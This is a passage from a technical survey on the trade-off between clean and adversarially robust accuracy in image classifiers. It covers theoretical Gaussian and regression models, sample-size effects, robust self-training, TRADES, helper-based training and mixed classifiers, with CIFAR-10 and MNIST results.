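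In the best pairing for Gaussians, the attacker moves both classes towards each other by a fixed amount, at most ε in each feature. In the example at ε = 0.2, this leaves two Gaussians that differ only in the first feature, with means of ±0.8. No classifier can tell these apart with more than 78.8% accuracy. The soft-thresholded linear rule reaches this limit, so it has the highest robust accuracy of any classifier, including neural networks. Because the clean-optimal rule is essentially unique, no other classifier can match its 92.1% clean accuracy and also reach 78.8% robust accuracy.

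### When the two rules coincide

The conflict depends on the shape of the perturbation set, and it disappears for the same two Gaussian classes when the attacker is ℓ2-bounded. The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation points from one class mean towards the other, so it shortens the vector μ without turning it. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best robust weights are μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) if ε < ‖μ‖₂. When the classes are equally common, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, so the same rule maximizes both clean and robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still lower than its clean accuracy.

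Bhagoji and colleagues show that one rule is best at every radius whenever the norm that limits the attacker matches the norm that describes the spread of the data. Independent features with equal variance spread equally in all directions, which matches an ℓ2 ball but not an ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, so it gains most when the rule spreads its weight over many weak features. The same rule can still be best with and without an ℓ∞ attacker if all the informative features have means of the same size and ε is smaller than that size, because subtracting ε then shrinks the means equally and leaves their proportions unchanged.

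The agreement under ℓ2 also requires the two classes to be equally common. Dobriban and colleagues show that when one class is more common, the weights keep the same direction but the threshold shifts in that class's favour. An attack brings the classes closer together, so the features provide weaker evidence and the class frequencies should count for more.

They illustrate this with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. Their formulas give 88.8% clean and 79.2% robust accuracy for the clean-optimal rule, against 86.3% and 81.4% for the robust-optimal rule. Clean accuracy differs by only 2.5 points overall, but the gap is much larger for the rare positive class, where the clean-optimal rule recognises 62% of clean examples and the robust-optimal rule only 35%. Under attack, the clean-optimal rule does slightly worse than always predicting the common class,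 which would give 80% on both measures.

With three classes in a row, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle class. An input assigned to that class is safe only if it lies more than ε from both boundaries. If the region for the class is less than 2ε wide, no input in it is safe, and keeping the region only exposes the neighbouring classes to attack. Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust rule of this form ignores the middle class until the class is common enough, then abruptly gives it a region wider than 2ε. The same happens under an ℓ2 attacker. A rule that ignores the middle class misclassifies every clean input from it.

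### What changes when the means have to be learned

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the means. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) derives clean and robust accuracy for linear classifiers that learn from a sample. In the analysis, the numbers of examples and features grow without limit at a fixed ratio. The result depends on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly with enough margin to withstand the attack. The data are almost always robustly separable when the ratio of examples to features is below a critical value, and almost never when it is above.

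| Attacker's norm | Robustly separable training data | Training data not robustly separable |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged | It raises clean accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | It lowers clean accuracy | It first raises clean accuracy as ε grows, then lowers it |

The difference between the norms remains with a finite sample, but the sample also affects clean accuracy. When the means are known and the classes are equally common, defending against an ℓ2 attacker doesn't change clean accuracy, so any improvement must come from correcting errors that normal training makes on a finite sample. In one of their examples with an ℓ∞ attacker, clean accuracy falls, rises and falls again as the training radius grows. A gap measured at a single radius can therefore combine the unavoidable loss of accuracy from dropping weak features with a benefit or harm that more data would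 change. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training can help real networks when training images are scarce.

### Non-robust features in real images

Soft thresholding implies that a robust linear classifier should ignore features whose correlation with the label is below about ε, while a normal one should use them. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digits 5 and 7 in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. They treated each pixel as a feature and measured its correlation with the label. The normally trained classifier gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a certain threshold.

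The experimenters then trained a classifier normally on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is close to a direct test of the mechanism, because the experimenters controlled which features the classifier could use. But the test involved only two digits and a linear classifier, for which each feature is a pixel. Some of the weak correlations may also be accidents of the sample, which a normally trained classifier would use as readily as real ones.

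In deep networks the features are combinations of many pixels, and nobody can list them and measure each one. The evidence is less direct. For CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues trained the same residual network normally, adversarially, and on batches containing half clean and half perturbed images. The normal network had 92.20% clean accuracy. The others had:

| ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial training: clean / robust | Half and half: clean / robust |
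|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% / 69.92% | 90.13% / 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% / 57.79% | 88.27% / 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% / 41.93% | 84.72% / 37.56% |

The adversarially trained network's clean-accuracy gap widens from −2.6 points at the smallest radius to −12.6 at the largest, as every explanation of the trade-off predicts. Including clean images in each batch recovers some clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by a similar amount, so leaving clean images out of training doesn't by itself explain the gap.

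Pictures of what the networks respond to give some independent support. Tsipras and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss. For normal networks, a map of these effects looks like noise, while for robust ones it follows edges and other visible parts of the object. When they attacked robust networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training, the altered images often looked to people like members of another class, whereas the perturbations that changed normal networks' predictions looked like noise. The two kinds of network evidently rely on different properties of the image, but the pictures don't show how much each property contributes to accuracy.

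Bhagoji and colleagues concluded from the Gaussian model that useful but non-robust features arise from a mismatch between the limits people set for the attacker and the geometry of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made a similar observation at the same time and tested it on photographs. They perturbed training images until a normal network assigned them to other classes, relabelled them with those classes, and trained a new network on them. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified ordinary test images much better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct labels of unaltered images.

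That result shows that such patterns exist in photographs, which the theory of Tsipras and colleagues requires. It doesn't show that every adversarial perturbation works through them, since some could exploit quirks of a single network that have no predictive value for other images. It also doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a network must lose by ignoring these patterns. In the Gaussian example, twenty-five weak features add 8 points of accuracy because the strong feature is right only 84.1% of the time. If the robust features of photographs were enough to identify nearly every object, a network could ignore the others and lose almost no accuracy.

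### Directions that can be defended without losing accuracy

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, every weak feature is both useful and easy to reverse, so defending against changes to it always lowers accuracy on clean data. In other data, a useful feature may be hard to reverse. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2025) studies linear classifiers on data whose features come in blocks, and allows the geometry of the attack to differ from that of the data. It scores each direction in the input space separately for usefulness and robustness. As in the work of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features, and the theory describes the trained classifier exactly in that limit.

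The two scores identify the directions in which robustness reduces clean accuracy the most, as well as directions that training can defend without reducing accuracy at all. The Gaussian model suggests the simplest case, a feature with a mean of zero. Such a feature carries no information about the label, so a classifier loses no accuracy by becoming insensitive to it. A classifier trained normally on a finite sample may still give that feature some weight, which an attacker can exploit.

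Tanner and colleagues also find that defending non-robust features during training helps, and that protecting all directions uniformly is an effective defence. This is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, since training against changes to a fragile feature makes a classifier stop relying on it. Tanner and colleagues' results concern linear classifiers on artificial data, where one can calculate how useful and how fragile each direction is. For a deep network trained on photographs, an experimenter would first have to estimate both.

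## Too few training examples

No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, however much training data is available. Such a classifier does exist on other distributions, but a limited training set may not contain enough information to identify it. If a lack of data causes the trade-off on photographs, more examples should remove it.

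### Robust accuracy can take many more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a distribution on which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy, but high robust accuracy requires more examples as the number of features grows. The distribution is the mixture of two equally common Gaussian classes from the previous section, but with d features, means yθᵢ and a standard deviation of σ instead of 1. The vector of means θ has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. For large d, noise can therefore almost hide the mean of any single feature, and the classes are then easy to tell apart only because there are so many features.

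The learner doesn't know θ. It estimates θ by averaging the training inputs, after reversing the sign of those with label −1, and uses the estimates as the weights w of a linear rule. Schmidt and colleagues prove three things:

- One example gives a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- Against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d gives a robust error of at most 1%. For very small ε, one example is enough.
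- With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. Always predicting the same class does about as well.

The last result holds for deep networks as well as linear rules, even with unlimited computing power. It assumes that σ is at the top of its range, and it averages over random mean vectors θ. Without that average it would be false, because an algorithm with the correct θ built in needs no examples.

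The factor √d comes from how noise enters the formula for linear rules. Clean accuracy is now Φ(w·θ / (σ‖w‖₂)), and the attacker again lowers the numerator by ε‖w‖₁. Errors in the estimated weights largely cancel in w·θ, because some are positive and some negative, but not in ‖w‖₁, which sums absolute values. With n examples and a lot of noise, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, although the true means have size 1. The attacker's effect drops below the signal only once n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ², and σ² is proportional to √d.

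Suppose there are a million features, every mean is 1 or −1, σ is 19 and ε is 0.25. The averaging rule then has these accuracies:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 3% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 94% |
| 30 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

The proof of the lower bound considers a learner that has seen n examples. Its best description of a new input from class +1 is a Gaussian centred on an estimate of θ, and for class −1 it is the same Gaussian centred on minus that estimate. The estimate lies close to zero because a few noisy examples are weak evidence. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than ε in absolute value, an attacker can shift both Gaussians so that they are centred on zero, and the learner cannot tell them apart. More data would let the learner distinguish the classes here, but not in the bound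 of Bhagoji and colleagues, which also relies on attacked inputs becoming identical.

This theorem explains low robust accuracy, but not a loss of clean accuracy. With 30 examples, the rule in the table is nearly perfect on both measures.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of classifier. In the Bernoulli model, the second distribution that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, every feature and every θᵢ is +1 or −1. Each feature equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times 1 over the fourth root of d. One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy. To be robust, a linear classifier needs at least about ε²d / log d examples, which is close to √d when ε is about as large as τ. When ε is above 3τ, no linear classifier is robust. But a perturbation smaller than 1 can't change the sign of any feature, so a classifier that first rounds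 each feature to +1 or −1 removes the perturbation and reaches 99% robust accuracy with one example.

Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, whose images are almost entirely black and white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed thresholding step, and the network reached good robust accuracy with significantly fewer training images. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values aren't close to binary. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

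They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house-number digits. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough for both accuracies to level off, clean accuracy reached its maximum with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did.

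### How correctly labelled examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues show how robust training can reduce clean accuracy, whereas a lack of data alone might only keep robust accuracy low. In their model, perturbations never change the correct answer, and one linear function is right on every clean and perturbed input, yet training on correctly labelled perturbed inputs still raises clean error.

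The task is linear regression, in which the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Clean error is the average squared difference between this number and the correct one. With fewer examples than features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the method uses the one with the smallest Euclidean length. This rule stands in for whatever determines which of the many functions that fit the training set a deep network learns.

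Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three uncorrelated features, with true weights (1, 0, 1). The average squared value is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is (0, 0, 1). Only its first weight is wrong, by 1, so the mean squared error on clean data is 1 × 1² = 1.

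Now add the input (1, 1, 0). Its correct output is also 1, so it counts as a perturbation of the training input that preserves the answer, although not a small one. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution splits the total equally, giving (½, ½, 1). The clean error rises to

1 × (½)² + 4 × (½)² = 1.25

The new weights are closer to the true ones in Euclidean distance, but the clean error is higher. The added example moved part of the weight error from the first feature to the second, where it counts four times as much because that feature's values are larger. If the second feature's average squared value were below 3, the example would have lowered the clean error. Another example, (0, 1, 0) with output 0, would determine the weights completely and bring the error to zero.

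Raghunathan and colleagues' general theorem divides the error in the original weights into a part v, which the added examples correct, and a part u, which remains. If Σ is the matrix of average products of the features, then

reduction in clean error = vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of correcting v and is never negative. The second can be negative if v and u had partly cancelled each other's effect on the predictions. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and u is (½, −½, 0). The first term is 1.25 and the second is −1.5, so the clean error rises by 0.25.

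Three conditions each guarantee that the added examples do no harm:

- Σ is the identity matrix, so that errors in all weights count equally.
- The original and added inputs together span the whole space, which leaves nothing undetermined.
- There is a single added input, and it is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, adding (1, 0, 0) would remove the error and adding (0, 1, 0) would leave it unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 0) mixes two directions of unequal importance.

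They illustrate the same effect with a curve. The input is a number t, and the correct output is t rounded down, so the true function is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a perturbation moves an input slightly to the right on the same stair. The method fits the cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that has the least curvature. When the training set contains only whole numbers, this spline is a straight line, which is correct for almost every input. Adding perturbed inputs forces the spline to be flat on each stair that the data cover. The least curved way to continue past the last of these stairs is also flat, so the predictions fall further and further below the staircase. When the added points fill each stair, the ratio of the robust fit's clean error to the normal fit's grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs.

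The harm arises because the method minimises length or curvature without regard to which inputs are common. The harm also requires the true function to be more complex than the one normal training finds, as the staircase is more complex than the line. Nobody knows exactly what training a deep network minimises when many functions fit the training data, so applying this explanation to photographs is an analogy that experiments have to test.

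### Robust self-training

The three-feature example suggests a remedy, which is to choose among the robust solutions by their effect on predictions instead of by their length. This requires knowing which inputs are common, and unlabelled inputs are enough for that. Robust self-training (RST) uses them in this way. Carmon and colleagues and two other groups proposed it in 2019 to raise robust accuracy. It has three steps:

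1. Train a model normally on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets.

In the linear version that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse, the new model must fit the labelled examples and give the same output for every allowed perturbation of an input. Among these models, the method selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the normal model's. In the example, the first two weights must still add up to 1, but the method now minimises 1 × (first weight)² + 4 × (second weight)². The resulting weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Their clean error is 1 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.2, compared with 1 for the normal model and 1.25 for the shortest robust solution.

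They prove that in this setting RST never has a higher clean error than the normal model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The true weights satisfy all the robustness constraints, so moving the normal model to the nearest point that satisfies them cannot take it farther from the true weights, where distance is measured by the effect on predictions. The proof assumes a linear true function, noiseless outputs, perturbations that preserve the answer and unlimited unlabelled inputs.

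Photographs satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. Raghunathan and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For some of these networks, they added 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had taken from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues, penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and perturbed images. Carmon and colleagues' method combines TRADES with RST.

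| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency only | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| RST with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

RST improves clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points over adversarial training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points over TRADES. Robust accuracy was measured with the PGD attack, so the true values may be lower. RST also gave clean and perturbed images equal weight, which can raise clean accuracy by itself. Half-and-half training did so in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, but their robust accuracy fell, while RST's rose.

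The labels from the normal model are essential. Robust consistency training uses the same unlabelled images but only trains the network to give the same prediction for an image and its perturbations, whatever that prediction is. Its clean accuracy is 8.6 points below that of RST with adversarial training.

The clean-accuracy gap is smaller in these results, but it remains. RST with adversarial training is 3.4 points less accurate on clean data than the normal network, and 4.6 points less accurate than the network that had normal self-training on the same extra images. The second comparison is fairer because both networks use the same data. The theorem's guarantee that clean accuracy won't fall doesn't carry over to this radius.

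At smaller perturbation radii, robust self-training (RST) nearly eliminates the loss of clean accuracy. A smaller network, a WideResNet-40-2, reached 94.63% clean accuracy with normal training. At a radius of 2/255, it reached 92.69% with adversarial training and 95.15% with RST. At 1/255, it reached 94.15% and 95.58%, respectively. Both RST networks are more accurate than the normal one, but they also had 500,000 more training images, and the comparison doesn't include a WideResNet-40-2 with normal self-training. On the larger network, normal self-training raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points, more than RST's gain over normal training at either radius.

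RST also helped where robust training alone did not reduce clean accuracy. Training against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding RST raised it to 95.8%.

### Whether the gap closes as the training set grows

Raghunathan and colleagues also varied the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 1,250 to the full 50,000. The clean-accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew, and they infer that it could disappear with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with adversarial training raising clean accuracy when there were few examples and lowering it when there were many.

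The two experiments overlap less than this suggests. The benefit that Tsipras and colleagues found with few examples was clearest on MNIST and less pronounced on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. The networks and training settings also differed. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the results nearly agree. With half the images clean and half perturbed at 2/255, Tsipras and colleagues found a gap of −2.1 points, and Raghunathan and colleagues found −1.9. The experiments differ in how the gap changes as the training set grows to that size, and neither goes beyond 50,000 images.

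Raghunathan and colleagues used a perturbation radius of 2/255 because their network was too small to fit the perturbed training images at larger radii. Their curve therefore can't show whether more data would close the much wider gap at 8/255, the radius used in most published comparisons.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that the effect of more data depends on the size of ε relative to the signal. They study two Gaussian classes, an ℓ∞ attacker and a loss that is linear in the model's score, with a cap on the size of each weight. For a feature with mean μ, every additional example lowers the clean loss if ε is well below μ. If ε is just below μ, the clean loss falls, then rises, then falls again as the sample grows. If ε is at least μ, the clean loss eventually rises with every additional example.

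The middle regime comes from an error in Min and colleagues' formula for the trained weights. With this loss, adversarial training sets each weight wᵢ to maximize wᵢuᵢ − ε|wᵢ|, where uᵢ is the feature's average in the training set after the sign reversal for label −1. If |uᵢ| is larger than ε, the best choice is the largest weight with the same sign as uᵢ. If |uᵢ| is smaller than ε, the best choice is zero. In this second case, their formula gives the largest weight with the opposite sign, which is the worst choice. With the correct weights, more data lowers the clean loss at every ε below μ, with no rise in the middle.

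More data can still lower clean accuracy when ε is larger than μ. Suppose the feature's mean μ is 1, its standard deviation is 2 and ε is 1.5. A robust rule based on the true mean would give the feature zero weight, as soft thresholding does. In a small sample, however, the sample mean sometimes exceeds ε, and training then keeps the feature. This happens 31% of the time with four examples, 16% with sixteen and 2% with sixty-four. Because the feature is useful on clean data, clean accuracy falls as the sample grows and training discards the feature more often. This could also explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only with larger training sets.

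Some of Min and colleagues' results don't depend on the faulty formula. In simulations with a single feature, whose mean and standard deviation were both 1, they counted classification errors directly. As the training set grew, clean error fell for ε up to about 0.5, rose for ε above 1, and rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1. A middle regime may therefore exist for this loss after all. For a support vector machine with two such features, more data already raised clean error at ε = 0.7.

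They also prove a result for an artificial task in which pairs of points from opposite classes face each other across a line, each at distance μ from it. If ε is below 2μ, adversarial training makes no clean errors with any number of examples. If ε is larger, every additional example raises the expected clean error. To protect a training point, the boundary has to be more than ε away from it, which puts the facing point on the wrong side. Raghunathan and colleagues object that perturbations this strong change the correct answer. They are right about this task, because the ball of radius ε around each point contains a point of the other class, and more data can't resolve that conflict.

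The useful features in photographs probably differ in strength. More images would then help a robust network estimate the features that survive an attack, but would also lead it to drop fragile features it had kept by chance. The gap in clean accuracy could narrow or widen depending on which effect is larger, so its trend over a limited range of training set sizes is a poor guide to how large it would be with unlimited data.

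### Robust overfitting

The number of examples also matters because adversarial training generalises less well. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Its clean accuracy fell far less, to about 87%.

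In normal training, letting a very large network fit the training set perfectly usually does little harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing so in adversarial training greatly reduces robust accuracy on test images. They observed this robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving copies of the network during training and using the one that does best on images outside the training set. Rice and colleagues also tried several forms of regularisation and data augmentation, but none alone was significantly better than early stopping.

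Robust overfitting complicates the dataset-size experiments. Raghunathan and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and every network reached almost 100% accuracy on both clean and perturbed training images. The gap might have been different if they had stopped training earlier.

One candidate explanation is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model becomes larger. Rice and colleagues observed double descent in adversarially trained networks, but it didn't account for the overfitting. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that sufficiently large networks include infinitely many classifiers that fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and also have low robust error on new data. This requires good-quality data, well-separated classes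 and a suitable perturbation size. The necessary network size depends on how smooth the target function is, and some robust generalisation gap remains in any case. Their proof constructs the classifiers but doesn't show that adversarial training would find them.

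## Training methods that set the balance between the two accuracies

Even with a fixed training set and network, a developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. In plain adversarial training, developers do this mainly by changing the radius ε. TRADES, which robust self-training can use as its robust step, adds an explicit weight for this tradeoff. Several later methods are claimed to raise both accuracies.

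### Robust error as clean error plus boundary error

Every robust error is either a clean error or a boundary error, where the classifier gets the input itself right but the ball around it crosses the decision boundary. No input can be both, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that lowering one term can raise the other. The input x is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between −1 and +1 on intervals of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is −1 up to 0.1, +1 from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.

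| Rule | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal: follow the intervals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant: always predict +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

An attack can make the Bayes-optimal rule misclassify any input, because every input is within ε of an interval's edge. It can't change the constant rule's prediction, which is the same for every input.

In this example, an attacker can always move an input into an interval with the other label. The constant rule is over-robust because it is counted as correct when it predicts +1 throughout a ball, even though part of that ball belongs to class −1. The conflict also depends on the radius ε. If the intervals have width w and ε is smaller than w/2, the Bayes-optimal rule has a robust error of about 2ε/w. When ε is at most w/4, no rule has a lower robust error, so the Bayes-optimal rule minimises both clean and robust error.

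### The TRADES loss

Training can't minimise the two error terms directly. An error is either 0 or 1, so a small change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, they prove that

robust error − lowest possible clean error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate loss on clean inputs) + average of max φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ )

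where the maximum is over points x′ in the ball around x, and λ is any positive number. The function ψ depends on the choice of φ, and for the hinge loss ψ⁻¹ leaves its argument unchanged. The last term bounds the boundary error. If the ball crosses the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs for some x′. Their product is then negative, and φ is at least 1.

The paper also proves that no smaller bound of this kind holds for every distribution and classifier. The bound can still be loose on a particular dataset. In a test on the MNIST digits 1 and 3 with λ = 2, the robust error was 0.57%, while the bound was about 1.24%. The difference, which Zhang and colleagues call very small, is larger than the robust error.

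For networks with many classes, TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′))

where L is the cross-entropy loss and β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance. A training step works as follows:

1. The program copies each image in the batch and adds a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, the copy would start where the difference between the two outputs is smallest, and the gradient there is zero.
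2. It moves the copy in several small steps (ten for CIFAR-10) that increase the difference between the outputs, and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves.
3. It computes the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds β times the difference.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower this sum.

Plain adversarial training compares the output for the perturbed image with the correct label, whereas the second term of the TRADES loss compares it with the network's own output for the clean image. If the network misclassifies the clean image, this term rewards the same mistake throughout the ball, and only the first term, the loss on the clean image, pushes the network to correct it. In the interval example, a very large β leads to the constant rule and a very small one to the Bayes-optimal rule.

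### Moving along a curve

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights. They measured robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031 with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below is the gain in robust accuracy from the row above, divided by the loss in clean accuracy.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
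|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy slightly, and later gains lower it more. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

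Changing the radius in plain adversarial training traces a similar curve. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at different radii and tested all of them with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% |
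| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% |

A new method shifts the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy only if it beats every point the old method could reach with different settings. A result with higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy may just be a different point on the old curve.

TRADES at first seemed to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a WideResNet-34-10 with β = 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy to 56.61%. Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that plain adversarial training with early stopping matches nearly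 all the gains of newer methods, including TRADES.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training and another with TRADES, then tested the best checkpoint from each run with AutoAttack. Adversarial training reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%. TRADES was 2.1 points lower on clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher on robust accuracy, which looks like movement along the same tradeoff curve. Hou and Liu make the same point, citing work by Gowal and colleagues in which adversarial training reached comparable balances just by changing the perturbation radius.

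### Helper examples

Adversarial training may push the decision boundary further from an image than the perturbation radius requires, into regions where images of another class occur. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced helper-based adversarial training (HAT) in 2022 to limit this excess. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as TRADES with an additional term in the loss.

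After finding a perturbation δ, HAT creates a helper example x + 2δ, twice as far from the original image x. According to *HALO* (2025), the helper's label is the class that a separate, normally trained network predicts at x + δ. The TRADES terms favour the original class at x + δ. If the separate network predicts another class there, the helper favours that other class at x + 2δ. Training can satisfy both only by placing the boundary between these two points instead of further out.

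In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained with HAT has 84.90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The TRADES and adversarial training runs in *Robust Alignment* provide baselines for the same architecture:

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
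| Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 55.39% / 24.51% |
| HAT | 84.90% / 49.08% | 59.19% / 23.75% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than both baselines. On CIFAR-100, it has the highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy, so it may only have traded one for the other. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is also less clear for larger networks. A WideResNet-34-10 with HAT has 86.12% clean and 51.75% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 above has 87.49% and 50.96%. The HAT figures come from different papers than the baseline figures, so differences in training could account for a percentage point or two.

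### Mixing a robust and a normal classifier

A developer can also leave both kinds of training alone and combine the finished networks. The mixed classifier computes a probability for each class as

(1 − α) · normal network's probability + α · robust network's probability

and predicts the class with the highest result. The weight α has to be at least one half, since otherwise a fully confident normal network would decide every prediction, including the ones an attacker has manipulated.

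An attacker who completely controls the normal network can shift the comparison between two classes by at most 1 − α. The mixed prediction is therefore safe if the robust network's leading class stays ahead by at least (1 − α)/α throughout the ball. With α = 0.6, this margin is 0.67.

Suppose the robust network mistakes a clean picture of a dog for a cat, with a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.4 for dog, while the normal network is certain it is a dog. The mixture gives 0.30 for cat and 0.64 for dog, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat until the normal network is certain it is a dog, but the robust network still gives 0.85 for cat and 0.10 for dog. The mixture gives 0.51 for cat and 0.46 for dog, so the attack fails.

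Mixing works to the extent that the robust network is more confident when it is right, even under attack, than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, found this difference in confidence in many robust networks and increased it. They rescale the robust network's scores, push low ones towards zero and raise the result to a power, which widens large margins and narrows small ones. They also change the normal network's output to probability 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. A search over 512 combinations sets the method's four parameters, including α, without training either network. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier mixing method by the same group, requires additional training.

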